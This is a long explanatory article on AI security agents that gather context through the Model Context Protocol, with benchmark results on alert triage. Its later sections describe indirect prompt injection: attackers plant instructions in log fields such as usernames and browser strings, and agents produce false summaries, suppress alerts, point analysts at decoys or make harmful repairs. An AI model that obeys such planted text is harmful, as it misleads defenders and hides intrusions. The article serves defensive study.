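# Security agents that gather context through the Model Context Protocol: benefits, integration risks and human approval

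## How does a security agent gather context through the Model Context Protocol?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computer systems and responds to attacks on them, working largely from alerts. A security information and event management system (SIEM) brings together logs from laptops, mail servers, cloud accounts and login pages, and raises an alert when an entry matches a rule or departs from a usual pattern. Somebody then has to do alert triage, which means deciding whether to dismiss the alert as harmless or escalate it for investigation.

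Software vendors now sell security agents, which are language models that investigate or respond to alerts by calling tools, that is, by asking other programs to run a search or change a setting. Many of these agents reach the other programs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers one system's data or functions to an AI application, so a company might run one for its ticketing system and another for its cloud accounts. In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits.

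### Why an alert rarely settles the matter

Suppose an accountant works in a company's Leeds office, and her account signs in from Singapore for the first time, at 02:40. The SIEM raises an alert with the account name, time, network address and country. These details are correct, but they don't show whether anything is wrong. The log entry would look much the same if the accountant were on holiday, if her traffic passed through a privacy service with a server in Singapore, or if a thief had her password.

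For the similar case of a failed login, run.events' *Introducing Microsoft Sentinel MCP and Sentinel Graph* lists what an analyst would want to know: whether the account has elevated privileges, whether the address appears in threat intelligence feeds, whether other users show the same pattern, and whether the device has behaved suspiciously in other ways. Security tools can usually provide this information, but they do not normally hold the accountant's flight booking, which is why security teams also want their agents to have access to business systems.

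| Records | What would suggest an innocent login | What would suggest an intruder |
|---|---|---|
| HR | Approved leave, or a posting abroad that week | The accountant left the company last month |
| Travel | A booking to Singapore with matching dates | A booking to somewhere else on the same dates |
| Ticketing | A request, made before the trip, for laptop access abroad | A recent request to reset her second login factor, from a caller the helpdesk never verified |
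| Identity | Her usual laptop and her usual second factor | A new device, or a sign-in from Leeds twenty minutes earlier |
| Cloud | She opened the spreadsheets she opens every month | A bulk download, or a new rule that forwards her mail outside the company |

No single row is enough to decide the case. A booking to Singapore shows that she could be there, but an intruder who has been reading her mail would also know about the trip and could choose a server in that country. A missing booking means little if staff book their own holidays. The HR record also shows what her job lets the account reach, and therefore how much harm wrongly dismissing the alert could do.

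All of these lookups use read tools, which only retrieve information. Write tools change something. In this case they could end the account's open sessions, force a password reset, disable the account, cut the laptop off from the network, open a ticket, message her manager, or close the alert. If the login was hostile, even closing the alert does harm, because the intruder stays inside and nobody is looking. Disabling the account in error locks the accountant out of her work while she is abroad, but that mistake is easier to catch because she will complain.

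### From a fixed script to a chosen query

Context assembly means choosing the records a model will use for a decision, fetching them and adding them to the model's input. SOCs did something similar with enrichment scripts long before language models. For every foreign login, such a script might look up the network address, fetch the last thirty days of sign-ins and attach both to the alert. The script can branch, but only on conditions its author foresaw.

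An agent's model chooses each query based on what it has read so far, rather than following a sequence an engineer wrote in advance. For example, if the identity record shows that someone registered a new second factor for the account nine minutes before the login, the agent can search the ticketing system for a reset request. If it finds one, it can check in the HR system whether the phone number on the ticket belongs to the accountant. In a walk-through on Microsoft's community site, an agent works this way with a handful of tools. It fetches an incident (a group of related alerts), then the incident's alerts and the accounts or machines involved, and then runs its own log queries to fill gaps. Finally, it drafts a comment, which it posts only after the analyst approves.

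An agent that decides for itself what to fetch is harder to test than a script, because two runs on the same alert may fetch different records. If it misreads something early on, every later query can be misdirected. Everything the agent reads, including text written by outsiders, also influences what it fetches next. Some designs limit the agent's freedom. For example, Microsoft lets security teams save their own log queries as MCP tools, so the model chooses when to run a query but doesn't write it.

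### What happens in one exchange

The AI application is the host. For each MCP server it connects to, the host creates one client, a component that handles messages to and from that server alone. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, a server can offer tools, resources and prompts. Tools are functions the application can run. Resources are data it can read, such as a file or a database record. Prompts are reusable templates, such as a standard way to open an investigation. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Server Features*, the user picks a prompt, the application attaches a resource, and the model chooses when to call a tool. Security agents rely mostly on tools because the model has to be able to choose its next step.

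In the Singapore case the exchange would run like this.

1. The client may first send a discovery request, to which the server replies with the protocol versions and features it supports. This step is optional.
2. The client asks for the server's list of tools. Each tool definition has a name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema that sets out what inputs the tool takes. The host merges the lists from all its servers and gives the result to the model.
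3. The model, with the alert in front of it, produces a tool call: the name of the travel-booking search, say, with the accountant's staff number and a range of dates. The host intercepts the call and routes it through the right client to the right server.
4. The server runs the search in the travel system and returns the result, as text, as structured data or as both. If the call fails because a date was in the wrong format, the error message comes back the same way, so that the model can correct itself and try again.
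5. The host adds the result to the conversation. The model now reads everything it had before plus the booking, and either calls another tool or gives its verdict.

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) states as a design principle that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host keeps the full history and enforces these boundaries, so the travel server does not receive what the HR server returned. But the results from all servers enter the model's context, where text from one system can influence a call to another.

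The protocol leaves much of context assembly undefined, including how an application manages the context it receives. A server can return the same output in more than one form, and the Model Context Protocol project acknowledged in an August 2026 post that server developers cannot tell which form the model will read, because each client chooses. The project also acknowledged that models tend to choose tools less well as the list of tools grows. A company that connects every system it owns may therefore get an agent that investigates less effectively, in addition to the security risk.

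The model learns what a tool does from text that the server supplies, so tool descriptions also deserve some suspicion. A tool definition can include annotations, which are optional notes on how the tool behaves. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) page requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It also recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call.

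### The revision of July 2026

The specification uses dates as version numbers. The current version, 2026-07-28, replaced the revision of 25 November 2025. The maintainers have moved to two releases a year and are aiming for 30 March 2027 for the next one, according to the Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026). The project's roadmap (Model Context Protocol, 2026), updated in November, gives the same date, replacing an earlier target of December 2026.

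The largest change is that the protocol no longer has sessions. Before, client and server opened with a handshake and could keep a session going. Now every request carries its own protocol version and the client's capabilities, and any copy of the server can answer it. According to the project's changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a server that needs to connect one call with the next should return an identifier, called a handle, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. The handle for an open investigation, for example, is then in the model's context along with everything else there. The specification therefore advises that on a server with authentication, a handle should only name a thing and never grant access to it. The server should check the caller's authorization every time.

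Several smaller changes matter more to a SOC than to most users:

- A server's tool list may no longer differ from one connection to another, though it may still depend on the credentials in the request. An agent with read-only credentials can get a list with no write tools in it.
- For servers reached over the web, the name of the tool now travels in a header of the request. A gateway between agent and server can block account-disabling calls by name without opening the message.
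- A server can answer a call by asking for more input, such as a confirmation from the user, and the client then repeats the call with the answer attached. Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, expects to use this before a query that would delete data.
- Clients must not reuse credentials from one authorization server with another.

Authorization is still designed around a person approving access in a browser, which doesn't suit an agent that runs at 02:40. The maintainers list this mismatch among their priorities. No change in the changelog affects what happens to a result once it enters the model's context.

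### What current products can read and change

Microsoft hosts an MCP server for Sentinel, its SIEM. Through it, an agent can search the Sentinel data lake, which keeps security data for up to twelve years, and fetch incidents, alerts and evidence from Microsoft Defender, the company's threat-detection suite. One tool analyses a user account and returns a verdict, which is close to what the Singapore alert needs. It uses tables of alert evidence, sign-ins, cloud application events and identity information, and covers at most seven days. A user needs at least Microsoft's Security reader role to call the tools, and the triage tools follow the user's existing permissions. Microsoft also offers tools that build new security agents, but its list of the server's features doesn't include disabling an account or isolating a machine. The tools cover only Sentinel and Defender data, so an agent could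 see leave records or travel bookings only if the company had loaded them into the data lake.

Google's tools for its own security operations platform let an agent do more with cases. The agent can list cases and read their comments, and Google Cloud's *MCP Reference* suggests that it then add a comment with its findings. Another tool changes a case's properties, such as its description or owner, but cannot close the case. According to Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference*, only a separate bulk-closing tool can do that. An administrator can therefore withhold that one tool from an agent that should annotate cases but never close them. Google also lists a server that manages cases and automates response actions, which would include containment.

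Palo Alto Networks connects its agents to systems that other companies make. Its *Orchestrating the Agentic SOC* (2026) describes ready-made connections for Atlassian (whose Jira is a ticketing system), ServiceNow, GitHub and Cloudflare, and a generic one for any other MCP server. HR and travel systems would mostly use the generic connection. The set-up determines what an agent can change. For example, a team can configure one Atlassian connection with read-only tools for gathering context and a second that can also edit tickets. The product checks every hour for new or modified tools, and imported tools need a person's approval unless an administrator turns off this requirement. By default, anyone with access to a custom agent can run the tools attached to it.

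### One stream of text

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. That sequence includes the company's standing instructions to the agent, the analyst's request, the tool definitions and the text of every ticket the agent fetches. The host marks where each part begins, and developers train models to give the operator's instructions more weight than text inside a tool result. But the marks are tokens too, and the model has only learned in training to treat them as boundaries; nothing enforces this. With a database, by contrast, a programmer can send the command and the user's input separately, and the database will never run the input as a command. Returning the ticket as labelled structured data does not create that separation, because the model reads the labels and the contents in the same way.

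In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in data that a model reads while doing a task for someone else, such as the description field of a helpdesk ticket. The model may then follow them as though they came from its operator. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent, only to an attacker-writable field, which is a part of a record whose content an outsider or a compromised account can set. In the Singapore case, the intruder already controls the accountant's account and can probably file tickets in her name.

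This problem also exists without MCP. Microsoft offers the same account analysis through MCP and through Logic Apps, its ordinary workflow product. Palo Alto Networks documents a conventional connector that lists Google's security cases from a playbook without MCP. If the output of either goes to a language model with write permissions, the planted ticket is just as dangerous. MCP does add some exposure, because the model also reads tool definitions that come from outside. Its larger effect is probably to reduce the work of connecting another system, which used to require a custom script and someone to maintain it but can now take a few minutes on a settings page.

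## Does more context improve a security agent's judgement?

Connecting an HR system doesn't necessarily make an agent better at judging alerts. Without access to leave records, the agent could mishandle the Singapore login. The connection fixes the missing access, but the agent could still open the record of another employee with the same surname. It could also search the logs for other suspicious activity on the accountant's account, get no results, and take this as proof that the login was harmless.

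Three claims need separate tests: that access to more systems helps, that knowing how their records correspond helps, and that using the evidence better helps. The published experiments most strongly support the claim about using evidence better. They also suggest that knowing how records correspond helps, although that result comes from a company that sells this knowledge as a product. The evidence that access alone helps is weak, and no experiment isolates the effect of HR or ticket data.

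### Access to more systems

*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing the effect of access to context by itself. The researchers, from George Mason University and the security vendor Fluency Security, collected several thousand investigations from company SOCs, including unusual cloud logins, file access and permission changes. In the simplest set-up, a language model read an alert and decided whether it needed action. In another, a model could also call tools over MCP to fetch logs, device details and user records. The researchers' own design, also called CORTEX, gives the same tools to several agents with different jobs.

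Each set-up received an F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a system misses real threats or flags harmless alerts. On alerts that needed action, the model scored 0.61 without tools and 0.66 with them, while CORTEX scored 0.78. Tools therefore added 0.05, and reorganising the work added a further 0.12. The median time per alert was 28 seconds without tools, 45 seconds with them and 152 seconds for CORTEX.

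The benefit of tools could be larger than this, because the alerts already contained a lot of context. An alert about an Office 365 login, for example, included the location, the internet provider and a flag for first-time logins. The single model also used its tools only 1.3 times per alert on average. However, Wei and colleagues don't report a margin of error or the number of test alerts, so a difference of 0.05 could be chance. They also switched all the tools on together, so it is unclear how much the user records contributed.

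According to *Beyond the Hype* (2025), a better-known study by the industry association Cloud Security Alliance, analysts using Dropzone AI, a commercial agent that investigates alerts, finished 45–61% faster and were 22–29% more accurate than analysts without it. The organisers assigned participants at random, and the control group worked with Amazon's GuardDuty and Microsoft's Sentinel, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025). Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* reports that 148 people took part, investigating one alert about Amazon file storage and one about Microsoft's identity service.

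Random assignment makes it unlikely that the Dropzone group simply had better analysts. But the experiment compares a whole product with manual work, so it can't show whether the product helped because it reached more systems, searched them faster or wrote a good summary. Someone had also already escalated both alerts, so the experiment didn't measure how often the agent would wrongly dismiss an attack.

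Dropzone also had a stake in the outcome. Williams (2025) reports in *AI tools boost speed & accuracy for security analysts in SOCs* that the company supported the project as a corporate member, although the Cloud Security Alliance says Dropzone didn't influence the findings. The Alliance's press release (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025) presents the report as the work of both organisations.

### Matching one person's records across systems

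The accountant may appear in the HR system under a staff number, in the identity system under her work email address, and on GitHub under a username. Unless somebody has recorded that these identifiers belong to the same person, the agent has to guess. Matching by email address often works, but it fails if she changed her name or if a contractor registered with a personal address.

In *Cross-Vendor Sola ISPM Benchmark*, Yavin, Engelberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much this kind of knowledge helps the agent. They all work at Sola Security, which sells a security agent along with a map of how records in different systems correspond. ISPM, or identity security posture management, means checking who has access to what and whether the settings are safe. The 50 tasks are questions of that kind, such as which former employees still have access to the company's Amazon cloud. None involves triaging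 an alert.

The agent answered by querying live data from eight platforms: the HR system HiBob, the identity systems Okta and Azure AD, Amazon's and Google's clouds, Google Workspace, GitHub and the database service MongoDB Atlas. Yavin and colleagues ran it with four models and five levels of context. At the lowest level, the agent had to discover table and column names by trial and error. At the other four, it received the table layouts in advance. One of these levels provided only the layouts, one added Sola's relationship map, one added examples of earlier questions and the queries that answered them, and one added both the map and the examples.

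The agent could query the same eight platforms at every level, so the experiment measures the value of knowing about the records but not of having access to them.

Two language models graded each answer as wrong (0), partly right (0.5) or right (1). The agent attempted every task five times, and the most common grade counted. The average grades were as follows.

| What the agent received in advance | GPT 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
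|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Table layouts | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Layouts and relationship map | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Layouts and example queries | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

Full context improved every model. Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 0.58 to 0.78, which is the 34% relative gain that Sola headlines. The other models gained between 28% and 43%. The agent also needed about 70% fewer exploratory queries, which saves time and money.

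Table layouts added 0.07 to 0.11 to accuracy. The map added 0.02 to 0.06 on top of the layouts, and example queries added 0.05 to 0.08 on top of them. These figures in the table don't support the claim in Sola Security's *Security agents are only as good as the context they’re provided with* that the map gave the largest single gain in accuracy. Yavin and colleagues also measured how well the agent's links between tables matched those in the reference answers, and the examples did better than the map for three of the four models.

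The results for GPT 5.5 are less certain. A more detailed table in the same paper lists its full-context score as 0.74, and some of the percentages in that table are impossible with 50 tasks but consistent with 43. The map looks somewhat better for GPT 5.5 in that table, but it still adds less than the table layouts do.

The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.8 with full context, gave the right yes-or-no verdict in 94% of tasks. Of its answers, 60% were fully correct, 36% were partly correct and 4% were wrong. Sola Security says that it gave a complete answer in 78% of tasks, but that figure is the average grade, which counts a partly correct answer as half a point. An agent may correctly report that former employees still have cloud access but list only some of them. That is enough to open an investigation, but a team that closes only the listed accounts will leave the others open.

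Most of the improvement in verdicts came from the table layouts. Claude Opus 4.8 got 74% of its verdicts right with no context and 92% with the layouts alone. Documenting what each table contains therefore seems a sensible first step for a team that builds its own agent, and it doesn't require a proprietary map.

Knowing how records correspond probably helps less with ordinary alerts than with these tasks, because Yavin and colleagues built every task to need records from more than one system. One of the two graders, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also one of the models tested. Outsiders can read the questions but can't repeat the experiment, because the benchmark uses a real company's private data.

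A follow-up from the same company may solve the privacy problem. In *Open Security Benchmark*, Engelberg, Arenzon and Goldberg (2026) describe invented companies with roughly 75, 400 and 2,000 employees, and 127 tasks, 50 of which derive from the earlier benchmark. They leave out the links between systems because they consider matching a person across HR, identity and cloud records a hard and often unsolved problem. Outsiders will be able to run their own agents on this data, but the paper doesn't yet give scores for any agent.

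Neither benchmark tests what happens if the map is wrong. A wrong link could be worse than a missing one, because the agent might clear the accountant's login because of a colleague's holiday in Singapore. A team that maintains such a map should therefore show the agent how reliable each match is. An exact match on a staff number deserves more trust than a match between similar usernames.

### When a search comes back empty

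*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents do with evidence during triage. The researchers built a benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, by replaying four days of recorded logs through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM. The benchmark contains 1,247 alerts, of which 225 belong to an attack. The agent sees one alert at a time and has to dismiss or escalate it. It can use an MCP interface to fetch related alerts, search for a username or network address, count events, look for unusual patterns and identify machines.

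They compared five common ways of organising an agent, all using GPT-4.1. In the simplest, the agent made at most three tool calls and gave a verdict in one pass. In ReAct, the agent read each result before choosing the next search. Self-Consistency ran three such investigations and took a majority vote. In Self-Refine, the agent criticised its own verdict and could revise it. In Chain-of-Verification, it did this by writing and answering questions to check the verdict.

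All five approaches missed a large share of the attack alerts. The simplest did best but still dismissed 40.4% of them. Chain-of-Verification did worst, dismissing 70.2%, even though it used more than six times as many tokens. Lack of access doesn't explain most of these errors, because all five approaches had the same tools and 199 of the 225 attack alerts were escalated by at least one approach.

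The agents' most serious mistake was treating an empty search as proof that an alert was harmless. If an agent finds no other activity from the Singapore address, the login may be innocent, but the agent may also have searched the wrong hour or misspelled the username, or the intruder may not have done anything else yet. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of the attack alerts when its searches returned no records at all, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something.

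Across the five approaches, agents dismissed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 211 of these alerts (18%) were attacks. Attacks also made up 18% of the whole sample, so the agents would have been right about as often if they had closed alerts at random.

A SOC could easily overlook this mistake. If only one alert in a thousand is an attack, an agent that closes every alert after an empty search will be right 99.9% of the time. The team therefore has to check how the agent handles known attacks, because its overall accuracy will look excellent even if it misses every attack.

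Part of the pattern could arise because some attacks leave few traces, which would make them harder to recognise and also produce more empty searches. But on the 120 attack alerts where both the simplest approach and ReAct found records, the simplest approach escalated 85 and ReAct escalated a similar number, 79. ReAct ended up with no records much more often, which probably explains much of its worse result.

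Asking the agent to review its own verdicts made its decisions less accurate overall. With Self-Refine, it corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong. With Chain-of-Verification, it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. In 74 of the 95 changes under Self-Refine, the agent had found no new records and changed its decision after rereading the same material.

The agents also didn't investigate more thoroughly before dismissing an alert than before escalating it. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation. Dismissals should get the more thorough investigation, because a wrong dismissal is harder to catch than a wrong escalation. Dismissal therefore needs its own controls, like other actions with consequences.

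### How AIDA reduced the misses

Tsegai and colleagues then designed AIDA, a system that separates gathering evidence from judging it. It handles an alert in the following steps.

1. A model called the Strategist chooses what to search for, up to five times per round. An ordinary program runs each search and records whether it found something, found nothing or failed.
2. The Strategist commits to a verdict and cites the records that support it.
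3. A second model, the Adversary, sees the verdict and the records but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for contradictions and missing evidence.
4. A third model, the Judge, makes the final decision or asks for another round of searches. It may dismiss an alert only if there is evidence of an innocent explanation or the investigation was thorough enough to justify closing it.

On the same 1,247 alerts and with the same model, AIDA missed 7 attack alerts, or 3.1%. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the five standard approaches. Attacks made up 18.0% of the alerts, and by my arithmetic from the published precision and recall, only about 12 of the 230 alerts AIDA escalated were harmless. An investigation took 12.7 seconds on average and cost about 11 cents, compared with less than 2 cents for the simplest approach.

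The Adversary and the Judge did not cause the drop in misses. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time stopping the escalation of a harmless alert. It never reversed a decision to dismiss a real attack, and with GPT-4.1 it never triggered a second round. In a separate test on 300 alerts, the Strategist alone caught 50 of 54 attack alerts, the same number as the full system, with less than a fifth of the tokens. The extra models reduced false alarms from five to one.

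The improvement probably comes largely from the Strategist's instructions, which describe a missed attack as much worse than an unnecessary escalation. They also tell the model to try other search terms or time windows when it finds little, and not to treat a lack of supporting records as proof that an alert is harmless. The program that clearly labels empty and failed searches may also help. Tsegai and colleagues didn't test these parts separately. Still, instructions like these take almost no effort to add, and a SOC can try them on old alerts before it builds a system with several models.

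The instructions also suit this test. They include guidance that a scanning alert may itself be the only sign of an attack, and in the main sample, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from someone scanning a website for hidden directories or for weaknesses in WordPress. The researchers adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same four days. AIDA could perform quite differently on a stolen password or a dishonest employee. It missed all three alerts about service scanning, a type of attack that is rare in the sample.

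The results on a second set of recorded logs are somewhat reassuring. This set had 337 alerts, about 6% of them from attacks that included password cracking and data theft. AIDA missed one of the 20 attack alerts. The Strategist had searched for a web address that appeared only once, so it found only the original alert, and the Adversary and the Judge accepted its conclusion. Tsegai and colleagues didn't run the five standard approaches on this set, and both sets come from the same family of data.

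GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so newer models may make fewer of these mistakes. AIDA's results depend on the model. Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that anyone can download, matched GPT-4.1 on the 300-alert test, while Llama 3.1 8B caught only 5 of the 54 attack alerts. This limits another of Sola Security's claims, that context matters more than the choice of model. The claim fits the four models the company tested, which were all among the strongest available and scored within 0.09 of each other with full context. A team that picks a smaller model to keep its data in-house should test it first.

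CORTEX also supports the claim that better use of evidence helps, since it scored much higher than a single model with the same tools. But its agents made more than twice as many tool calls and followed calibrated rules, such as flagging two logins more than 500 miles apart if nobody could have travelled between them in time. The comparison therefore combines the effects of a better procedure, more evidence and more expert knowledge.

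### Past verdicts as context

Security teams also have records of how they resolved earlier alerts. If analysts closed three similar alerts about the accountant because she visits the Singapore office every quarter, the agent could recognise the pattern at once. Sola Security says its product uses old tickets and past approval decisions for this purpose. The benchmark didn't include past verdicts at any of its five levels. Its example queries show the agent how to find information, not what an analyst concluded.

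The other experiments don't test this either. Wei and colleagues switched off memory between alerts to keep information from leaking between cases. In ALERT-BENCH, the agent can look up related alerts but has no analysts' verdicts to consult. Older systems do learn from analysts' decisions. Wei and colleagues mention one, AACT, that imitates analysts to close harmless alerts automatically. They say such systems reduce the workload and miss few real threats, but are brittle when a new pattern appears and depend on a history that somebody keeps curating.

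Past verdicts can also spread mistakes. If an analyst wrongly dismissed the intruder's first login, the agent may treat the second one as familiar. The danger is greater if the agent reached the earlier verdict itself, because it would then be using its own guess as evidence. It is safer to store the reason for a verdict, the name of whoever confirmed it and the date the reason expires. For example, a trip to Singapore that ends on Friday does not explain a login the following Tuesday.

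### HR and ticket records

Of Sola's 50 tasks, 21 use HR records. Yavin and colleagues didn't repeat any of them without those records. Doing so would have had little point, because an agent can't, for example, list the former employees who still have cloud access unless it knows who has left. Testing whether HR data improves triage would require giving an agent the same alerts with and without that data and comparing the verdicts. There is even less evidence about ticket data, because none of the eight platforms was a ticketing system.

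ALERT-BENCH has no HR or ticket data, but Tsegai and colleagues name account roles, approved maintenance and change records as information that could settle ambiguous alerts. This information might matter because, in their results, three of the seven attack alerts that AIDA missed came from log lines identical to lines from harmless activity except for the time and a process number. The agent could not have told those lines apart by reading them more carefully, so it would have needed information from elsewhere.

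The argument for connecting HR and ticketing therefore rests mostly on cases like the Singapore login, where a leave record is directly relevant. The argument is reasonable, but a team can't calculate what a source is worth without knowing how many verdicts it would change. An independent field study could help, since none of these experiments followed an agent through a SOC's daily work, and Sola, Fluency Security and Dropzone each had a commercial interest in the result. Tsegai and colleagues say that AIDA could take in organisational records through additional tools without changing how it reaches a verdict. Adding invented leave and change records to ALERT-BENCH would be one way to run the missing comparison.

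## How can an attacker plant instructions in the records an agent reads?

People write much of what an agent reads during an investigation, such as the leave request that can explain the Singapore login, and some of those people may be attackers. Logs are the clearest example, because a log of an attack has to include what the attacker did. If an attacker tries to sign in with a made-up username, the login system may record it exactly as typed. An attacker who expects a language model to read the log can therefore type an instruction to the model in the username field.

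This form of indirect prompt injection doesn't require an account, a stolen password or malware. Whether it works depends on the model, the wording of the planted text and the agent's tools. In published tests, success rates for particular combinations range from zero to more than 90%.

### From a failed login to the model's context

Suppose the intruder in the Singapore case begins before he has the accountant's password. His text would travel like this.

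1. He does something that one of the company's systems records, such as attempting a login that fails. Failed actions suit him best, because developers want to know what caused an error and often have the system save the input.
2. The login system writes an entry. It sets the time and the format itself, but it copies the attempted username from him.
3. The SIEM collects the entry, splits it into fields and stores it. It may shorten long values or encode unusual characters, but it normally has no reason to remove a username that reads like an instruction.
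4. Something prompts the agent to look at the entry: an alert, a ticket, a regular schedule or an analyst's question.
5. The agent searches the logs through MCP, and the entry enters the conversation along with the other results.
6. The model chooses its next tool call, or writes its verdict, with the planted text in front of it.

Every component here works as intended. The failed login may raise an alert, but the alert makes the agent more likely to read the entry.

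Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, tested a route like this from end to end on agents that diagnose faults in IT systems. These agents read much the same logs as security agents. The researchers' program explored the public side of an application and sent it requests designed to fail, with planted text in as many fields as possible. On a test social network, 120 requests left 29 records containing the attacker's text. An outsider could also use the same burst of errors to start the agent's investigation, because the test set-up raised an alert after more than 100 errors in a minute.

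Pasquini and colleagues tested every combination of three applications, two agent designs, two models and three harmful "repairs", such as installing an old version of a program with a known weakness. They ran each combination five times, and in 90% of the 180 runs the agent proposed or carried out the attacker's repair. A language model judged whether the agent's repair matched the attacker's, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 judgements they checked by hand.

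The way a company logs events can make these attacks less likely to succeed, though an attacker can try again as often as he likes. The success rate was 97% on the social network but 82% on a hotel-booking application, which recorded only the web addresses of requests. Encoding those addresses garbled the planted text, and the agent sometimes ignored it. The rate was 92% on a test shop, where the agent was less likely to come across a planted record because it had many more records to read that an outsider couldn't influence.

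These were test applications, and a production SIEM may drop or alter fields that a test system keeps. In *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2026, Seymour catalogued the attacker-controlled fields that a production SIEM keeps, then tested whether text in each one reached the agents and changed what they did. The published abstract gives no figures, so it doesn't show which fields are the most dangerous in practice.

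### Who can write to each record

A single record can mix trusted and untrusted text, though companies tend to think of a whole system as one or the other. In an HR file, the employer usually sets the job title, while the employee writes the reason for a leave request. The table lists common fields that an attacker may be able to change, depending on each company's settings.

| Record | Fields that can carry planted text | Who can usually write them |
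|---|---|---|
| Web server and firewall logs | Requested address, browser identification, referring page | Anyone on the internet, even if the firewall blocks the request |
| Login logs | Attempted username and domain | Anyone who can reach the login service, with or without an account |
| DNS logs (which websites a device looked up) | The name looked up | Anyone who can get a company system to look up a name of their choosing |
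| Error trackers | Error message, supposed cause | Anyone who finds the key that a website uses to report errors |
| Device logs | Commands, comments in scripts | Anyone running a program on the device, including an intruder |
| Phishing and abuse mailboxes | Subject, message, attachments | Anyone who can send an email |
| Tickets | Title, description, comments, attachments | Customers or the public on an open portal; any staff account on an internal one |
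| Identity directories | Display name, profile text, device name | The account holder, if the company allows self-service; sometimes invited guests |
| HR forms | Application answers, preferred name, reason for leave | Job applicants before they are hired; employees afterwards |
| Cloud resource labels | Resource name, tags, description | Anyone with permission to create or label resources, including a compromised developer account |

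Security specialists have flagged many of these sources. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) treat browser identification, web addresses, message contents, DNS queries and attempted usernames as attacker-controlled. In IANS Research's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026), Jeff Brown adds intrusion alerts, fraud alerts, support tickets and vendor bulletins. The rows on directories, HR forms and cloud labels have less support. They are based on how companies commonly set up these systems, and none of the experiments in this section tested those fields.

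An outsider can fill in the fields near the top of the table immediately, and most of the others once he takes over an account. With the accountant's password, the Singapore intruder could file a ticket, edit her display name or submit a leave request, all under a real employee's name. He could also enter false information in those fields without giving the model any instructions, which is a separate problem. A malicious MCP server can also hide instructions in its tool definitions, but the company has to connect to the server first.

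### Four ways to mislead a security agent

Planted text can lead to at least four harmful results:

- **A false summary.** The agent reports the accountant's login but gives a Leeds address instead of the Singapore one.
- **A suppressed alert.** The agent dismisses the login as harmless, and nobody investigates.
- **A decoy investigation.** The agent points analysts towards an innocent employee or machine, and the intruder carries on elsewhere.
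- **A harmful tool call.** The agent uses its own permissions for the attacker, for example by changing a security setting or running his program.

Seymour lists another result, in which the planted text stops the agent from reaching any conclusion. The results can also overlap, since decoy investigations often start with a false summary. The harmful tool call requires an agent that can act, but the other results are possible even with an agent that has only read tools, as long as somebody relies on what it reports.

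### Three demonstrations with ordinary logs

*Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, from the security company LevelBlue, shows that a single log entry can be enough for an attacker to plant instructions. A consultant at SpiderLabs, LevelBlue's research team, gave three unnamed models one log entry each and asked them to summarise it.

The first entry came from a web server. The consultant had planted text in the browser identification, which the visitor's own software supplies, and the model's summary gave a false source address with no mention of the change. Planting the text in the requested web address also worked, and an attacker can do that from an ordinary browser. The second entry recorded a failed login over SSH, a common way to log in to servers remotely. The planted text was in the username, and the model's summary again gave a false address. An analyst who trusted either summary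 might block an uninvolved computer and leave the attacker's connected.

In the third demonstration, which LevelBlue's *Scenario 3* also describes, the consultant deliberately failed a Windows login, entering planted text as the username and domain. The model then reported that the attempt came from a payroll computer and recommended investigating that computer's address. A SOC could waste hours on this decoy.

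LevelBlue had expected these Windows fields to be too short for planted instructions, because the documentation it consulted limits usernames to 20 characters. In a test, Windows recorded 120 characters in each field. LevelBlue withheld the details while it reported this to Microsoft, whose security response centre decided that the issue did not meet its threshold for immediate servicing. That reply concerned the length of the fields, so it is little evidence of how Microsoft views prompt injection in general. A strict limit would make the Windows fields harder to abuse but would not change the web server fields.

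All three demonstrations are proofs of concept. LevelBlue shows one successful response for each entry but doesn't say how often the same text failed, and the models had only brief instructions. They show that the attack can work, but not how likely it is to work against a commercial product.

Attackers can also plant text in their own tools. Nakajima (2026), in slides for the Black Hat Asia security conference, cites a finding by the security company Sygnia that comments in a malicious script manipulated the summaries an AI tool wrote for SOC analysts. The script was written in PowerShell, a scripting language built into Windows. Comments don't affect how a script runs, but they can remain in the log, where the model reads them.

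### How often false labels and summaries succeed

Pandey and Bhujang quantified these results using artificial log entries, with text planted in the ones that recorded attacks. They had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, label each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. Each combination of job, wording and defence included 120 attack entries. The model had no tools, so its output could only mislead a person.

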